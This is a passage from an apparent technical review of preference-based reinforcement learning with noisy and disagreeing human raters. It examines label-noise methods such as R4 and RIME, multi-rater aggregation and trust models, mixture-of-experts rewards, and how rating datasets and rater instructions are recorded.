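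Kharyal and colleagues state that the analysis does not account for how R4 samples clips, and that ratings that corrupt the order, such as adversarial ones, may still harm the method. The sampling matters because R4 draws one clip from each observed class, however rare the class is. Suppose 90 of 100 clips are bad and 10 are good, and the rater puts 10% of each group in the wrong class. The observed "good" class then contains nine good clips and nine bad ones. In about half of all draws, the loss trains the model to rank one bad clip above another, which the model can only do by memorising the clips. The analysis also averages over many possible ratings of the same clip, but a clip usually has just one.

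Kharyal and colleagues shifted a randomly chosen share of the ratings up or down by one class on the double pendulum task. They chose this task because R4 and White and colleagues' older rating-based method finish at a similar level on it without noise. The older method failed even at low noise levels, and R4 with 80% of its ratings shifted did about as well as the older method with 10%. Shifting 80% of the ratings is less extreme than it sounds, because shifts that are equally likely to go up or down leave the average ratings in the correct order, and the derivation predicts that R4 can handle such noise. The experiment covers a single task and does not include a rater with a consistent bias.

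### Why filters miss structured errors

RIME's filter has a similar weakness, because it relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons are wrong. If the errors are random, about 20% of the labels in any large group of similar pairs are wrong, and the model can learn the right order from the rest. But if all 200 errors fall among 300 pairs that involve a jerky gait, two-thirds of the labels in that group are wrong, and the model learns the wrong order there. The 100 correct labels then have high losses, so the filter drops or even flips them.

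RIME's filter misses errors on close calls for a different reason. When the model predicts equal returns, either label has a loss of 0.69. The filter's threshold is above 0.69 whenever the largest trusted loss is below 0.69, so it accepts the label whether it is right or wrong.

Li and colleagues tested RIME on the six tasks it was developed on, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels wrong and five runs per setting. The table shows its returns on Cheetah with randomly flipped labels and with five kinds of structured noise.

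| Noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Large torque differences | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Small predicted margins | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar clips and small margins | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |
| Large torque differences and small margins | 522 | 497 | 403 | 79 |

RIME's average return was lower with structured noise than with random flips in 65 of 96 cases across the three DeepMind tasks and eight kinds of structured noise. The pattern varied by task. Noise on small margins was among the most damaging on Cheetah. On Walker with 30% errors, RIME scored 363 with random flips and 625 when the errors fell on pairs with large torque differences. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can easily recognise such errors because they share a visible feature. Errors on similar clips may do little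 harm because the clips usually earn similar rewards.

They also built an adversarial rater that puts its errors where RIME is least likely to detect them. It reduced RIME's return on Cheetah from 309 to 26 at an error rate of 40%, but on Walker it did less harm than random flips at every rate.

### When no filter does better

Li and colleagues also tested three methods without a filter on the same noise: PEBBLE, SURF, and RUNE, which encourages exploration where the reward models disagree. They report that RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Based on the final returns in their tables, the shares are lower, at 81%, 50% and 28%. On those returns, RIME beat PEBBLE in 28 of 32 cases on Quadruped and 21 of 32 on Walker, but only 13 of 32 on Cheetah.

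On Cheetah, the losses to PEBBLE were clearest when the wrong labels were on pairs with small margins, alone or combined with similar clips. PEBBLE had the higher return in all eight cases. For the combination at a 40% error rate, it reached 280 against almost 0. A filter can be worse than no filter if it removes correct labels and keeps wrong ones. SURF often did worst, probably because it creates extra labels from its own reward model, which multiplies the errors.

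RIME can also score lower than PEBBLE when the noise is random rather than structured. On Walker, with 1,000 labels and 30% of them flipped at random, RIME scored 363 in these experiments and PEBBLE scored 535. *RIME* reports 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE with the same error rate and number of labels. Both comparisons used only five runs per method, and scores varied widely between runs, so RIME's advantage on this task is uncertain even for the noise it was designed to handle.

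Knowing the structure of the errors helps. In a further test on Walker, Li and colleagues assumed that the errors were known to fall on pairs of similar clips and that the error rate was also known. Dropping that percentage of the pairs, starting with the most similar, consistently beat RIME alone. When the error rate was unknown, training only on the least similar half of the pairs helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. With human raters, a researcher would first have to find out what kind of errors they make.

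### Language models as raters

Li and colleagues used three sizes of the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL as raters to test whether structured errors arise without anyone programming them. The models compared single images from CartPole (the pole-balancing task) and Soccer (in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal). The table compares policies trained on the models' labels with policies trained on labels containing the same share of random errors.

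| Task | Parameters | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

On CartPole, the smallest model's labels led to higher returns than labels with random errors at the same rate, while the larger models' labels led to lower returns. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once, so these differences may be due to chance. No policy trained on either kind of label solved Soccer.

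They conclude that the models' errors resemble similarity noise. In one CartPole example, the pole leaned by almost the same angle in both images, but in opposite directions. Other errors came from missed details. In one Soccer image, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and preferred the other image.

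## When raters disagree with one another

When two raters pick different winners from the same pair of Hopper clips, one may have made a mistake, or each may have picked the movement they wanted. A method that learns from several raters has to assume one or the other. Most assume that all raters judge by one reward function R and differ only in reliability, so each rater k has a rationality coefficient βₖ. The alternative is to give each rater a reward function Rₖ and treat all of these functions as legitimate. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) assume a shared function. They leave differences in values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and consider the problem open there.

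### What pooling does

The simplest approach pools all the labels and fits one reward model as if a single person had given them. Suppose the raters share a reward function, but half of them have β = 1 and the other half guess at random. For clips with returns of 12 and 10, the pooled labels favor the better clip 69% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.80 under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. For returns of 20 and 10, they favor the better clip 75% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.10. The order is right, but a difference that should be five times as large is only 1.4 times as large. This can matter when a policy has to balance extra speed against the risk of a fall. No single β recovers both differences, because the first pair requires a value of 0.40 and the second 0.11. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof by Shirali and colleagues (2025) that a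 single model of this kind cannot represent a mixture of raters with different coefficients.

Suppose the raters have different reward functions. In the earlier example of the fast but ugly gait, clip A has a return of 12 and clip B a return of 10. If 60% of raters care only about speed and 40% also subtract 3 points from A for ugliness, all with β = 1, the pool prefers A 64% of the time. The fitted reward for A is then 0.56 points higher than for B, although the first group values A 2 points higher and the second values it 1 point lower. If the raters made no errors, the pool would prefer A 60% of the time, however strongly the minority preferred B.

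Pooling can also produce preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose one rater ranks three clips A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three clips have the same return, so the reward model learns nothing from the raters' nine pairwise labels, even though none is an error. Raters who share a reward function and are right more often than not can produce such a cycle by chance, but the cycle disappears as more raters answer. A cycle that persists shows that the raters apply different criteria, although some of those criteria may rest on misperceptions.

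### Combining several labels for the same pair

If several raters label each pair, a program can merge their answers before it trains the reward model. The obvious rule is a majority vote, which wastes information when raters differ in skill. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (32.4%), if the best rater and exactly one other are right (43.2%), or if only the two weaker raters are right (3.6%). The total is about 79%, lower than the best rater's 90%.

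The optimal rule weights each vote by the log-odds of that rater being right, ln(p / (1 − p)). The best rater gets a weight of 2.20, and the other two get 0.41 each. Their combined weight is 0.81, so they can never outvote the best rater, and the accuracy returns to 90%. It would take six such raters in agreement to overrule the best one. The weaker votes still affect how certain the label is: when both disagree with the best rater, the probability that the best rater is right falls from 90% to 80%.

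Nobody knows the raters' accuracies in advance. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the accuracies together with the true labels. For comparisons, it works as follows.

1. The program takes the majority answer to each comparison as a first guess at the true label.
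2. It estimates each rater's accuracy from how often the rater agrees with the current labels.
3. It uses these accuracies to compute the probability of each possible true label, as in the weighted vote above.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities until the estimates stop changing.

In the example, the first pass gives accuracies of 82%, 76% and 76%, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Further passes move the estimates towards 90%, 60% and 60%. For ratings, the method can estimate a separate error rate for each combination of true class and reported class, so it can describe a rater who often calls neutral clips bad but rarely calls good clips neutral.

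### Crowd-PrefRL and the spectral method

The raters' accuracies also affect how often they agree with one another. An answer counts as +1 if the rater picks the left clip and −1 if the rater picks the right one. If each side is equally likely to be correct and the raters err independently, the average product of two raters' answers is (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1). In the example, this average is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the best rater paired with either of the others, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the two weaker raters. A program given only these averages can compute √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, which is 2p − 1 for the best rater, so that rater is right 90% of the time.

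With more raters, the averages form a table with a row and a column for each rater. The leading eigenvector, the single list of weights whose products best reproduce the table, is then proportional to 2p − 1. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses these weights for a weighted vote, a technique from 2014 called the Spectral Meta-Learner. The diagonal of the table can distort the weights, because raters always agree with themselves, however often they err. If the diagonal entries stay at 1 in the three-rater example, the weights are 1, 0.77 and 0.77, and the vote becomes a plain majority again. The distortion matters less in large crowds.

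Chhan and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters whose error rates lay mostly between 15% and 40%, a range they chose because an earlier study had found human error rates of 12% to 37%. For Walker, they drew 100 random crowds of 7 raters, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. The spectral labels had fewer errors than majority labels in about 90% of the crowds, and they were almost always more accurate than the crowd's best rater. The gain in accuracy over majority labels was usually 0 to 4 percentage points and was larger when the raters' error rates varied more.

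They then trained policies on the labels of two crowds of 15. In the crowd where the spectral method had an advantage of about 4 points, it led to higher returns than the majority vote on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah, and its returns on Walker and Quadruped were close to those from error-free labels. In the other crowd, the two rules produced similar labels and the returns differed less. These results cover one crowd of each type, and the averages leave out the best two and worst two of ten runs.

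Every rater has to label every pair, a limitation that Chhan and colleagues acknowledge. These repeated labels provide considerably less information than labels on different pairs would. If raters err 25% of the time, one answer to a balanced comparison carries 0.19 bits, so 15 answers to 15 different comparisons carry 2.8 bits. Fifteen answers to the same comparison can carry at most one bit, because they can only show which of two clips is better. The experiments did not test whether spreading the labels over more pairs would have produced better policies.

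Chhan and colleagues also used the weights to look for minority groups of raters. In a version of Hopper with two reward functions, 11 simulated raters judged clips by forward speed and 4 by height. When the clips came from a policy early in training, a cutoff near zero separated the minority's weights from the majority's higher ones. With clips from later in training, the groups were indistinguishable, because the hopper jumped higher in the clips where it also moved faster, so both groups preferred the same clips. In a crowd of 150 with a minority of 40, a clustering program using the early clips found the two groups of raters without being told how many to look for. Merging the labels within each group then gave error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

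A rater who wants height and one who answers carelessly can get the same low weight, so the weight is not enough to tell why a rater disagrees. However, raters who want height would agree with one another more often than their weights predict, which independent errors would not cause. This agreement would not prove a difference of taste, since raters who all misjudge the same kind of gait also agree with one another.

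### A trust value for each rater

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust-PBRL, a method that does not need several labels for the same pair. It adds a trust value αₖ for each rater to PEBBLE's reward model. This value replaces β in the Bradley–Terry formula and may be negative. If clip A has a return of 12 and clip B a return of 10, a rater with α = 1 prefers A 88% of the time, and a rater with α = −1 only 12%. A rater with a negative value might have misread the instructions and be picking the worse clip. A negative trust value reverses all of this rater's labels, whereas a filter such as RIME's can at best remove or flip them one at a time.

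The trust values and the reward model learn from the same labels. With the returns held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to αₖ for one comparison is

(p − y) × (R(A) − R(B))

where p is the predicted probability of A, and y is 1 if the rater picked A and 0 otherwise. Suppose the returns are 12 and 10 and αₖ is currently 0, so that p is 0.5. If the rater picks A, the gradient is −1, and training raises αₖ. If the rater picks B, the gradient is +1, and training lowers it. A reliable rater who picks A 88% of the time produces an average gradient of −0.76, so trust rises. A reversed rater produces +0.76, so trust falls below zero. For a random rater the average is zero. If a random rater's trust has drifted up to 1, p is 0.88 and the average gradient is (0.88 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.76, which pushes trust back down.

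Hosseini and colleagues modify this method by limiting each trust value with a tanh function and dividing all the values by the largest in absolute size, so that the largest is always 1 or −1. This fixes the scale, which comparisons alone do not determine. They also weight each rater's contribution to the reward model by the absolute size of the trust value, which reduces the influence of random raters faster. A rater with one-eighth of full trust then has 1/64 of a fully trusted rater's influence instead of 1/8. They update the reward model and the trust values separately, so that the extra weights do not directly affect the trust values.

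### A reward and its negative

The formula depends only on the product of trust and the difference in returns, so reversing the sign of every return and every trust value leaves all probabilities unchanged. Two explanations therefore fit the labels with the same loss. In one, three raters want the Hopper to stay up and a fourth answers in reverse. In the other, the raters want the Hopper to fall, but three answer in reverse and only the fourth is reliable. The two explanations lead to opposite policies.

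Hosseini and colleagues resolve this through their choice of initial values. They set the last layer of the reward network to zero, so every clip starts with a return of zero, and they give all raters equal trust. The first update is then an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels, and the larger side determines its direction. Once the returns roughly follow that side's ranking, its members' trust values rise and those of the other side fall. The reliable raters must therefore outnumber the reversed ones, but they need not be a majority of the whole group, because random raters favor neither side on average.

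In synthetic tests without a robot, Hosseini and colleagues tested each group of four raters 200 times. They counted a run as correct if the learned returns had a correlation above 0.5 with the true returns.

| Raters | Correct from a large random start | Correct from a zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

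With a large random start, the first returns favour an arbitrary direction before any label has an effect, and the trust values adapt to it. This explains why the results are unreliable, but not why they are well below 50% when most raters are reliable. The starting point does not have to be exactly zero. In tests of four mixed groups of raters over a range of starting scales, the results for groups with more reliable than reversed raters were correct at least 92% of the time up to about the scale of an ordinary network's random start.

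Hosseini and colleagues then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed raters in a group of ten. From a zero start, about 99% of runs were correct when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. Results were near chance when the two types were equal in number, and wrong when there were more reversed raters. Raters who reversed fewer of their answers received proportionally weaker negative trust. Those who reversed only a quarter or half ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it, so the method mostly ignored them.

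Hosseini and colleagues also prove when the labels determine the solution up to its sign and a constant added to all returns. Comparisons must link all the clips, directly or through other clips, and pairs labelled in common must link all the raters in the same way. The condition on raters is necessary because, if two raters judge entirely separate clips, doubling the trust assigned to one rater and halving the differences in return between that rater's clips leaves the fit to the labels unchanged. In the robot experiments no two raters label the same pair, so the theorem does not apply. The shared network connects the raters instead, because an upright Hopper looks much the same in everyone's clips and the network tends to give it a similar reward.

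### Trust values in control tasks

In their main control experiments, Hosseini and colleagues used four simulated raters, three with β = 1 and one that was either reversed or random, and averaged results over ten runs. With the reversed rater, TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85% on Sweep Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a hole. RIME reached roughly half of that, while PEBBLE and the label-mixing method MCP stayed near zero. On Cheetah, TriTrust-PBRL's return was about 800, compared with at most 570 for the others. Its advantage was smaller on both tasks when the fourth rater was random. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed rater put RIME and MCP at a disadvantage, because neither method was designed to handle one.

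Walker experiments with five raters show that a reversed rater can be more useful than a random one. With two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed, the method scored 533 after 500 comparisons, but it scored 263 when a random rater replaced the reversed one. Once the method has learned that a rater is reversed, that rater's answers carry as much information as a reliable rater's, while random answers carry none. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and the experiment used only five runs per setting.

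Hosseini and colleagues also compared their formula with a version of the Dawid–Skene approach that uses the same reward network but makes different assumptions about errors. In this version, rater k has probability q of giving the Bradley–Terry model's answer and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Both raters in the table are somewhat unreliable.

| Model of the rater | Returns 12 and 10 | Returns 20 and 10 |
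|---|---|---|
| Trust value of 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Correct answer with q = 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

A trust value models the errors raters make on close calls, which disappear when the difference is large. The alternative, q, models slips such as pressing the wrong key, which can happen however large the difference is. On Walker, the trust-value method reached a return of about 950, while the q method reached about 850 and fell to 700 late in training. This comparison favoured the trust values because the simulated raters were programmed to make the kind of errors that trust values model. The result could reverse with raters who often press the wrong key.

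The robot experiments only show that the method works when its assumptions hold, because all the raters were simulated and each kept a fixed coefficient. The method also treats a difference of taste as unreliability. If the other raters prefer speed, a rater who prefers a smooth gait will agree with them on clips where the faster robot also moves smoothly, and disagree on clips where it flails. A single trust value averages these cases, so the rater looks careless even though every answer was deliberate.

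### Raters who know some movements better than others

A rater may also be good at judging one part of a task and poor at another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let the rationality coefficient depend on the pair of clips. Each of their four simulated raters is most reliable on a particular kind of clip, and the coefficient falls along a bell curve as clips differ from that kind. Pairs that mix different kinds of clips can therefore fall outside every rater's expertise.

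They compared training PEBBLE by asking a random rater about each pair with training it by asking the rater who had the highest coefficient for that pair. Choosing raters by coefficient raised the average return from 259 to 890 on Walker and from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task. They call both improvements significant, but with five runs per method and standard deviations of over 330, a t-test on the pole-balancing result gives a p-value of about 0.13. Asking about pairs of similar clips, which are more likely to fall within one rater's expertise, raised the return on Walker slightly further, to 950, but lowered it on pole-balancing to 580, perhaps because very similar clips are uninformative. A rule that also favoured pairs on which the reward models disagreed reached 939 on Walker and 794 on pole-balancing.

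The program knew each simulated rater's expertise exactly, so these results show how much that knowledge can help but not how to obtain it. Expertise is hard to estimate because the labels depend only on the expertise coefficient multiplied by the difference in returns. If the coefficient can vary freely from clip to clip, we can't tell from one rater's labels whether two clips are nearly equal or the rater judges them poorly. Having several raters who share a reward function helps, because if one answers a question consistently and another does not, the difference must come from their expertise.

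According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues (2025) estimate raters' expertise and the reward together. They work with a fixed data set of one-step decisions, so the method does not have to control a robot over time. They also assume that no rater is reversed, and use a small set of trusted labels to choose which version of the model to keep.

### Choosing whom to ask

A program that knows how reliable each rater is can also choose which one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Freedman et al., 2023) describes an algorithm for making this choice when each rater's rationality coefficient is known in advance. The algorithm picks the rater whose next answer should most reduce the expected error in the program's beliefs about the reward.

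A rater who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. If the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, their frequency shows how much better one clip is than the other, whereas a perfect rater's answers show only which clip is better.

Freedman and colleagues account for the cost of asking raters and plan when to ask. At each step, their program can either act and collect a reward it does not see, or pay a rater to compare two outcomes. Asking too early wastes money on questions that will not change its actions, while asking too late means acting on a poor estimate. The program plans several steps ahead by simulating possible answers. In a task of recommending research papers, it did better than methods that asked all their questions during a fixed initial period. It also did better when it chose a specific rater than when it left the choice open.

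The approach has not been shown to scale to a simulated robot. Freedman and colleagues deliberately keep the set of possible reward functions small so that they can calculate exactly, which would be impossible with a neural network. In their setting, an action's effect also doesn't depend on what came before. Erskine and colleagues estimate the raters' reliability during training and ask them about the actions whose value is most uncertain. Their raters judge single actions as right or wrong, and the learner also sees the ordinary reward. They test the method on simple games and blood glucose control.

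### "Diverse preferences" with one hidden reward

Xue and colleagues simulate 100 raters who all judge by the same hidden reward, although the paper's title suggests a method for raters who want different things. The simulated raters differ only in how they err and how readily they report ties, and a randomly chosen rater answers each question.

Their method changes PEBBLE's reward model and ignores who gave which label. An encoder network turns each state and action into a Gaussian distribution over a set of hidden variables, and a second network turns a sample from this distribution into a reward. Besides the usual loss on the labels, training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1:

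L = φ × divergence + label loss

If the encoder gave every state the standard Gaussian, the divergence would be zero, but the reward model could not tell any states apart. The penalty makes the encoder keep only differences that reduce the label loss by more than they increase the penalty, so isolated wrong labels are harder to memorise. Xue and colleagues set φ to 100, an unusually large value. On Cheetah, the return rose from about 200 at φ = 1 to 400 at φ = 10 and nearly 600 at φ = 100.

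The divergence also sets the weight of each reward model in an ensemble. If three models have divergences of 2, 1 and 1 for a given state, their weights are proportional to e², e and e, or 58%, 21% and 21%. This is meant to give less weight to a model with little information about the state, which should stay close to the standard Gaussian. But a model that has memorised a wrong label may also have a large divergence, so the divergence measures confidence rather than accuracy.

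With labels from the 100 raters, PEBBLE achieved about half its perfect-rater return on Walker and did not learn a usable policy on Quadruped. The new method almost matched the perfect-rater result on Walker and was near-optimal on Quadruped. On Cheetah, its advantage over PEBBLE grew as the number of raters rose from 1 to 10 to 100. These are good results for noisy labels, but the experiment cannot show what happens when raters want different movements. The method learns one reward function for everyone and has no record of who gave each label, so it has to treat a minority's wishes as errors.

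### PrefMoE: several reward functions, chosen by clip

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits several reward functions. The name refers to a mixture of experts, where the "experts" are parts of a neural network, not people.

1. Two shared networks process the sequence of states and the sequence of actions in a clip.
2. Four expert networks each combine these two sequences in their own way and predict a reward for every step.
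3. A gating network looks at the whole clip and gives each expert a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
4. The final reward at each step is the weighted average of the four predictions.

Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the combined reward, plus a penalty if the experts' average weights become unequal. Without this penalty, one expert soon gets most of the weight. Yuan, Wang and colleagues expect the experts to specialise in different criteria, such as stability and forward progress.

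In the PrefMoE experiments, reward models were trained on stored human labels, and policies were then trained offline. The labels came from 100 people for the D4RL tasks and ten for the Meta-World tasks. PrefMoE was compared with a model that scores each step separately, the same kind of model with an offline version of RIME's filter, and PrefMMT, which is equivalent to PrefMoE with one expert. The table shows averages over five runs, as normalised scores for D4RL and percentage success rates for Meta-World.

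| Tasks | Step by step | With RIME's filter | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six D4RL running and hopping tasks | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Two D4RL ant mazes | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five Meta-World tasks | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The text reports that PrefMMT narrowly won on the medium-sized ant maze and attributes this to a lack of diversity among the raters, but the table of scores shows PrefMoE ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

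The best evidence that PrefMoE's experts help with disagreement comes from varying the number of raters while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With labels from 10 people, PrefMoE and PrefMMT did about equally well on the D4RL running and hopping tasks. As the number rose to 100, PrefMMT's score fell sharply and PrefMoE's hardly changed. But additional raters bring more errors as well as more tastes, so PrefMoE's advantage may come partly from tolerating errors better. When Yuan, Wang and colleagues randomly flipped an extra 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and PrefMMT kept 74%. The extra experts also give PrefMoE more parameters, which might account for some of the gain.

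PrefMoE cannot distinguish differences in raters' preferences from rating errors, because its gating network takes the clip as input but not the rater's identity. If one person prefers the fast clip and another the smooth one, the model still gives each clip a single return and predicts the same answer for both people. It can learn that raters tend to use one criterion for clips of running and another for clips of recovering from a stumble, but the result is still a single, more complicated reward function. The scores measure hidden reward or task success, so they cannot show whether a policy satisfies people who want something else.

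Modeling differences of taste requires knowing which rater gave each label. In the gait example, rater k's reward could be modeled as R − cₖU, where U is the ugliness of the clip and cₖ is a weight fitted to that rater's answers. The researcher could then group raters with the same weight and train a policy for each group, or deliberately choose a compromise. The weight would still not show whether rater k dislikes the gait or misjudges its speed.

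### Personal scales in ratings

Two raters can disagree even if they have the same reward function and make no mistakes, because one is stricter than the other. The ordered-logit model can represent this by giving each rater their own thresholds. For example, if a clip has a return of 6 and there is no rating noise, a strict rater with thresholds of 5 and 8 gives it the middle of three ratings, while a lenient rater with thresholds of 2 and 5 gives it the highest.

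| Rater | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Lenient | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The strict rater will most likely call the clip neutral and the lenient rater will most likely call it good. A model with one set of thresholds has to treat this disagreement as noise. With personal thresholds, both labels support a return near 6. The model could also allow some raters to be more consistent than others by multiplying the distance between the return and each threshold by a rationality coefficient specific to each rater.

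The thresholds are meaningful only if the raters' clips are comparable. A rater who calls most clips bad may be strict or may have seen mostly bad clips. Researchers can tell these apart by assigning clips at random or giving every rater some of the same clips. Otherwise, telling them apart depends on how well the reward network detects similarities between different raters' clips.

Twenty labels from a rater give only a rough estimate of that rater's two thresholds. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each rater's estimates towards the group average, and further for raters with fewer labels. If raters' true thresholds vary with a variance of 1 and the estimate for one rater has an error variance of 1, the best estimate is halfway between that rater's own estimate and the average. With four times as many labels, the error variance falls to about 0.25 and the estimate moves only a fifth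 of the way to the average. *PEBS* applies shrinkage to ratings of language-model answers, fitting an offset and a slope for each rater instead of separate thresholds.

The rating methods for continuous control could use the raters' identities in simpler ways. White and colleagues set the class boundaries by counting labels, and a program could do this separately for each rater if the raters saw similar clips. R4 compares one clip from each class, so it may rank a lenient rater's "good" clip above a better clip that a strict rater called "neutral". Drawing all the clips for a comparison from one rater would avoid this. Neither method, as described earlier, fits separate thresholds for each rater, and it is uncertain whether any study in continuous control has done so.

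## How the datasets are collected, structured and shared

Methods that fit thresholds or a trust value for each rater need data showing who gave which label. Because methods that pool all the labels do not need this information, a researcher who collects labels for one experiment can easily fail to record it, even if a later experiment will need it.

### What one record has to hold

A record is everything stored about one answer. For other researchers to reuse it, it should contain:

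- the clip, either as a copy of its states and actions or as an index into a public recording
- the label exactly as the rater gave it, with the options or scale the rater could choose from
- a code for the rater, which need not reveal a name
- the instructions, the worked examples and the speed of the video
- skipped questions, kept apart from ties
- the order of the answers, or the time of each one
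- the hidden reward at each step, if the task has one

Storing a clip as an index into a recording saves space, because the index needs only a starting point and a length, while a 200-step Hopper clip contains 2,800 numbers, 14 for each step. The index also shows which clips come from the same episode. But it points to the wrong movement if someone loads a different version of the recording, so the record has to include the version.

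The hidden reward is more useful when recorded for each step than as a total. In the earlier example of the myopic rater, clip A had the higher return, but the rater picked clip B because its reward came late. That choice would look like a mistake to someone who had only the two totals.

Yuan and colleagues list their Hopper clips as 200 steps long at 50 frames per second. If each frame shows one step, a clip lasts four seconds but covers only 1.6 seconds of simulated time. Raters would then have watched the robot at 40% of its real speed, which could make a jerky gait look smoother.

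The table compares three datasets. Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings for their study of R4, while Yuan and colleagues collected mostly comparisons from crowd workers through their platform, Uni-RLHF. In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to compare simulated humanoid robots copying recorded human movements. The entries are based on the papers' descriptions, so the files may contain more than the table lists.

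| Part of the record | Kharyal and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | States and actions | Part of a stored recording | Five-second window of a simulation |
| Label | A number on the rater's own scale | Left, right or equal | Left, right, similar or cannot compare |
| Rater | Separate files for each rater | No field in the printed format | Recorded |
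| Instructions | Described in detail | Printed in full | Criteria listed in order |
| Skips | Allowed, storage not described | No separate option for comparisons | Separate label |
| Order of answers | Not described | Not described | Fixed, shuffled task order |
| Hidden reward | Total for each clip | Available for the source tasks | None, but pose errors are available |

### Three sets of instructions for one robot

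The instructions given to raters are the best evidence of the criterion they were trying to apply. Three groups have asked people to judge Hopper, and each gave its raters a different criterion.

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to look first at movement to the right and then at height. Yuan and colleagues put stability first. Under their instructions, a robot that hops normally ranks above one that lands badly or is about to fall, and distance decides between two that both hop steadily. Kharyal and colleagues described a scale that rises from an immediate fall to a brief attempt to stand, then a single hop, then several hops in a row without falling. The scale does not include speed or distance.

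Suppose clip A shows a Hopper that covers two metres but lands off balance, and clip B shows one that hops steadily for one and a half metres. Under their respective instructions, the 2017 contractors should pick A and Yuan and colleagues' crowd workers should pick B. If a researcher pools the two datasets without the instructions, this disagreement will look like noise, even though every rater followed the instructions they were given. The hidden reward is also higher for A as long as neither robot falls, so crowd workers who follow their instructions will sometimes contradict it. For Walker2d, the crowd workers' instructions also rank a normal walk above walking on one leg, regardless of distance.

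Instructions can also leave raters without guidance. The Hopper raters on Uni-RLHF had to favour low energy use, which depends on torques that a video does not show. In two of the driving tasks, raters had to prefer a car that was more than 3 metres per second faster, and otherwise the car that stayed in the target lane. They could report a tie if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second and the cars spent about the same time in that lane. No rule covers two cars that both stay in the lane but differ in speed by 1 metre per second.

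To repeat a study, a researcher also needs the program that showed the clips. Knox and colleagues released theirs, including the part that taught participants the task, along with the comparisons from their grid game.

### The ratings collected for R4

Kharyal and colleagues trained a SAC agent for 1,000 episodes on Reacher and 1,500 on Hopper, recorded its movements, and sampled clips from them at random. Eight people took part in a session of about an hour. Each gave informed consent, read the instructions, and practised on as many clips as they liked. Each person who rated Reacher scored 159 clips, and each who rated Hopper scored 115. The published plots show seven raters for Reacher and six for Hopper, so five people must have rated both.

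Afterwards, participants answered questions about themselves and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Kharyal and colleagues report a low workload, but this finding is based on five people at most, because the questionnaire was introduced partway through the study and the first three participants never saw it.

Raters chose their own scales, with at least two classes. They could use 0 and 1, 0 to 9, or anything else that felt natural. They could replay a clip, and the instructions encouraged them to skip it if they were unsure. If a rater gave the lowest rating and then saw something worse, they could add a lower class, such as −1.

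Adding a class changes the meaning of earlier labels. Suppose a rater starts with a scale from 0 to 4 and gives 0 to every fall. After 60 clips, a Hopper collapses immediately and the rater introduces −1 for such cases. From then on, 0 means a fall after some attempt to stand. R4's loss ranks every clip rated 0 above every clip rated −1, even if some of the clips rated 0 earlier show equally bad collapses.

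An ordered-logit model could handle this if it had the order of the answers. It would use different probabilities for the two kinds of zero:

P(early 0) = 1 − P(1 or better)

P(later 0) = P(0 or better) − P(1 or better)

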